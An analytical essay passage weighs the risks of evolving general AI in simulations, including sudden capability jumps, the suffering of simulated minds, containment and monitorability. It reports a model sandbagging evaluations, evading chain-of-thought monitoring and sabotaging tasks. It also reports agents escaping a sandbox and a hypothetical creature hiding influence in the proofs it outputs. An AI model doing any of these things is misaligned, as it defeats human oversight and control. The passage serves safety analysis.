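Waiting until deployment to check a system may be too late if a capable one can appear during the run. Clune considers this the largest ethical concern specific to his approach. A scientist could unknowingly combine the right ingredients with enough computing power, go to sleep, and wake up to find that the experiment had produced sentient life. He thinks this is unlikely to happen soon and expects signs of progress first, but he does not rule out a sudden jump.

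The timing of events on Earth gives his concern some support. Suppose a computer took one year to simulate the 600 million years since the first nervous systems. It would cover the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split in less than four days. The roughly 300,000 years of our own species would take a little over four hours, and the 5,000 years of written history less than five minutes. Even if the whole run took thirty years, it would cover our species' entire past in under six days.

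People might also fail to recognise a general AI that had evolved in a simulated world. Most intelligence tests rely on human language and objects familiar to people, so a creature that had mastered its own world might fail all of them.

The operators could pause the simulation at regular intervals, save the world, study its most capable creatures, and continue only if they were satisfied. Pausing deals with the simulation's speed, but the reviewers would still need a test that works on an alien mind and the patience to use it while competitors carried on. Clune fears that if violent competition between creatures produced general AI faster, some organisation would use it despite the danger.

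He published his proposal anyway, arguing that people rarely choose not to invent a powerful technology and that society is better off knowing the risks in advance. This defence is reasonable if evolution is a fast route to general AI, but if it is slow, publicity could create a risk that people would otherwise have avoided.

### Beings that might suffer

Even a perfectly contained run could harm the creatures inside it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. One of his examples was a superintelligence that creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study, then destroys them once it has learned what it can. A run that evolved minds like ours could also create and destroy conscious minds, since selection works by letting some creatures die before others.

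In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes the fear behind such calls, which is that mass-producing artificial agents could cause suffering on a vast scale and of kinds humans cannot comprehend.

Natural evolution is a discouraging precedent for evolving AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that the biological path to human-level intelligence presumably involved many orders of magnitude more experience than one human life. On Cotra's figures, a population of 10²¹ worms over 10¹⁶ seconds adds up to 10³⁷ seconds of life. The roughly 10¹¹ people ever born have lived perhaps 10²⁰ seconds in total. If a second of a worm's life mattered only a trillionth as much as a second of a person's, the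 worms' lives would still matter a hundred thousand times as much in total as all human lives so far.

The objection assumes, first, that a computer program can have experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reported a median estimate of 90 per cent for the probability that this is possible in principle. Sceptics think that experience may require a biological body. The estimate is also only about possibility, so it does not mean that any particular evolved creature would have experiences.

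Some of the experiences would also have to feel bad. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) suggests that many conscious agents would have such experiences, because acting in the world tends to involve judging situations as good or bad. The objection also assumes that suffering matters morally in any kind of being, and that a run could not reach general AI without producing creatures that suffer.

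The beach creatures give little reason for concern, because they do not remember or learn and have no obvious way of judging whether their situation is good or bad. Nobody can prove that such a simple system feels nothing, but the same worry applies more strongly to much larger networks, such as those that recognise faces on phones.

A negative reward is not evidence of pain either. The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found gave a creature −0.05 at each step when it was hungry and thirsty. Adding 0.05 to all four rewards in their table would leave no negative numbers. With their discount of 0.99 per step, it would also raise the long-term value of every action by the same amount:

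0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5

If pain were just negative reward, a designer could eliminate it by adding a large enough constant to every reward, and the best action in each situation would stay the same.

The moral objection becomes stronger as creatures gain memory, learning and some sense of how well they are doing, the abilities that a designer hoping for general AI wants to evolve. Saving dead creatures instead of deleting them would only partly answer this objection. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* considers a similar plan for Emma, a fictional digital copy of a human brain, and concludes that backing her up would reduce the risk of wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation.

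### What evolution loses beyond gradient training

The practical alternative to an evolved general AI is a language model trained with gradients, which also lacks a proof and a full explanation. Some developers now hope to rely on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

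According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's guidelines require evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers check the training data and repair scoring programs that a model could cheat. An undirected world has no training data or scoring program, so its designers could review only its rules.

Evolved AI may be easier to contain than a language model. The beach creatures need no internet connection or coding tools, and they know nothing about people. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on a lot of text about computers and networks before it is put in a sandbox.

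The greatest disadvantage of evolved AI is that it is harder to monitor. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. An AI that evolved in a world without human language would produce no such text for a monitor to read.

This advantage of language models is shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, but concluded that developers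 need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A low number of flags is less reassuring when less of a model's reasoning is visible, though OpenAI's monitoring also covers the model's actions.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Gradient training does not guarantee readable reasoning, so developers would have to protect it on purpose.

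Tests can miss problems with either method. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after further work. Engineers could do the same with a frozen evolved network, and could even correct it with gradient training. They could not do so with a population that kept evolving after release.

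The biggest losses therefore come from developing in an isolated world rather than from selection itself. A language model keeps its human language when engineers adjust it with evolution strategies, while a creature that learned by gradient training in a world without people would have no human language.

### Positions in between

The most cautious intermediate position is to evolve creatures only for research. This suits today's small worlds, but a larger world could become dangerous or cruel, and nobody knows at what size. A ceiling on computation would help. A ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP would allow runs about 16,000 times as large as the largest on the beach, yet still be 21 orders of magnitude below Cotra's total for evolution. The ceiling could not guarantee safety, because nobody knows how much computation a shortcut might save. A rule against creatures that both remember and learn would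 address the moral objection more directly, but it would rule out some of the most interesting experiments.

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how far each new product may differ from earlier ones, so that the system's overseers can keep up. They also suggest letting the system explore only behaviours close to those known to be safe. Either limit could exclude the unusual lineages that make varied populations worth having.

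Another option is to let capabilities grow only as safeguards do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Perplexity could not measure the capability of an evolved creature that had never seen human text, so regulators would need a different measure for evolved systems. Monitoring would probably be the hardest requirement for such a creature to meet.

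Engineers can also use evolution purely as a search tool and keep only the outputs they can check, as AlphaEvolve's users do. This has the best record of these approaches and doesn't require anyone to create a mind, but it only works for problems where outputs can be checked reliably.

People who want to evolve minds could restrict those minds' contact with the outside world. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI isolates its models in several layers and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also said that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone, a lesson it drew from July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

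A simulated world could be more isolated than that, but the people running it would still have to take something out of it for the world to be useful. They could accept only answers that a separate program had verified. If they asked for the two prime factors of a number, only one answer would be correct, so it could not carry a hidden message. But a mathematical proof can take many valid forms, and a capable creature could choose one that would influence the reader.
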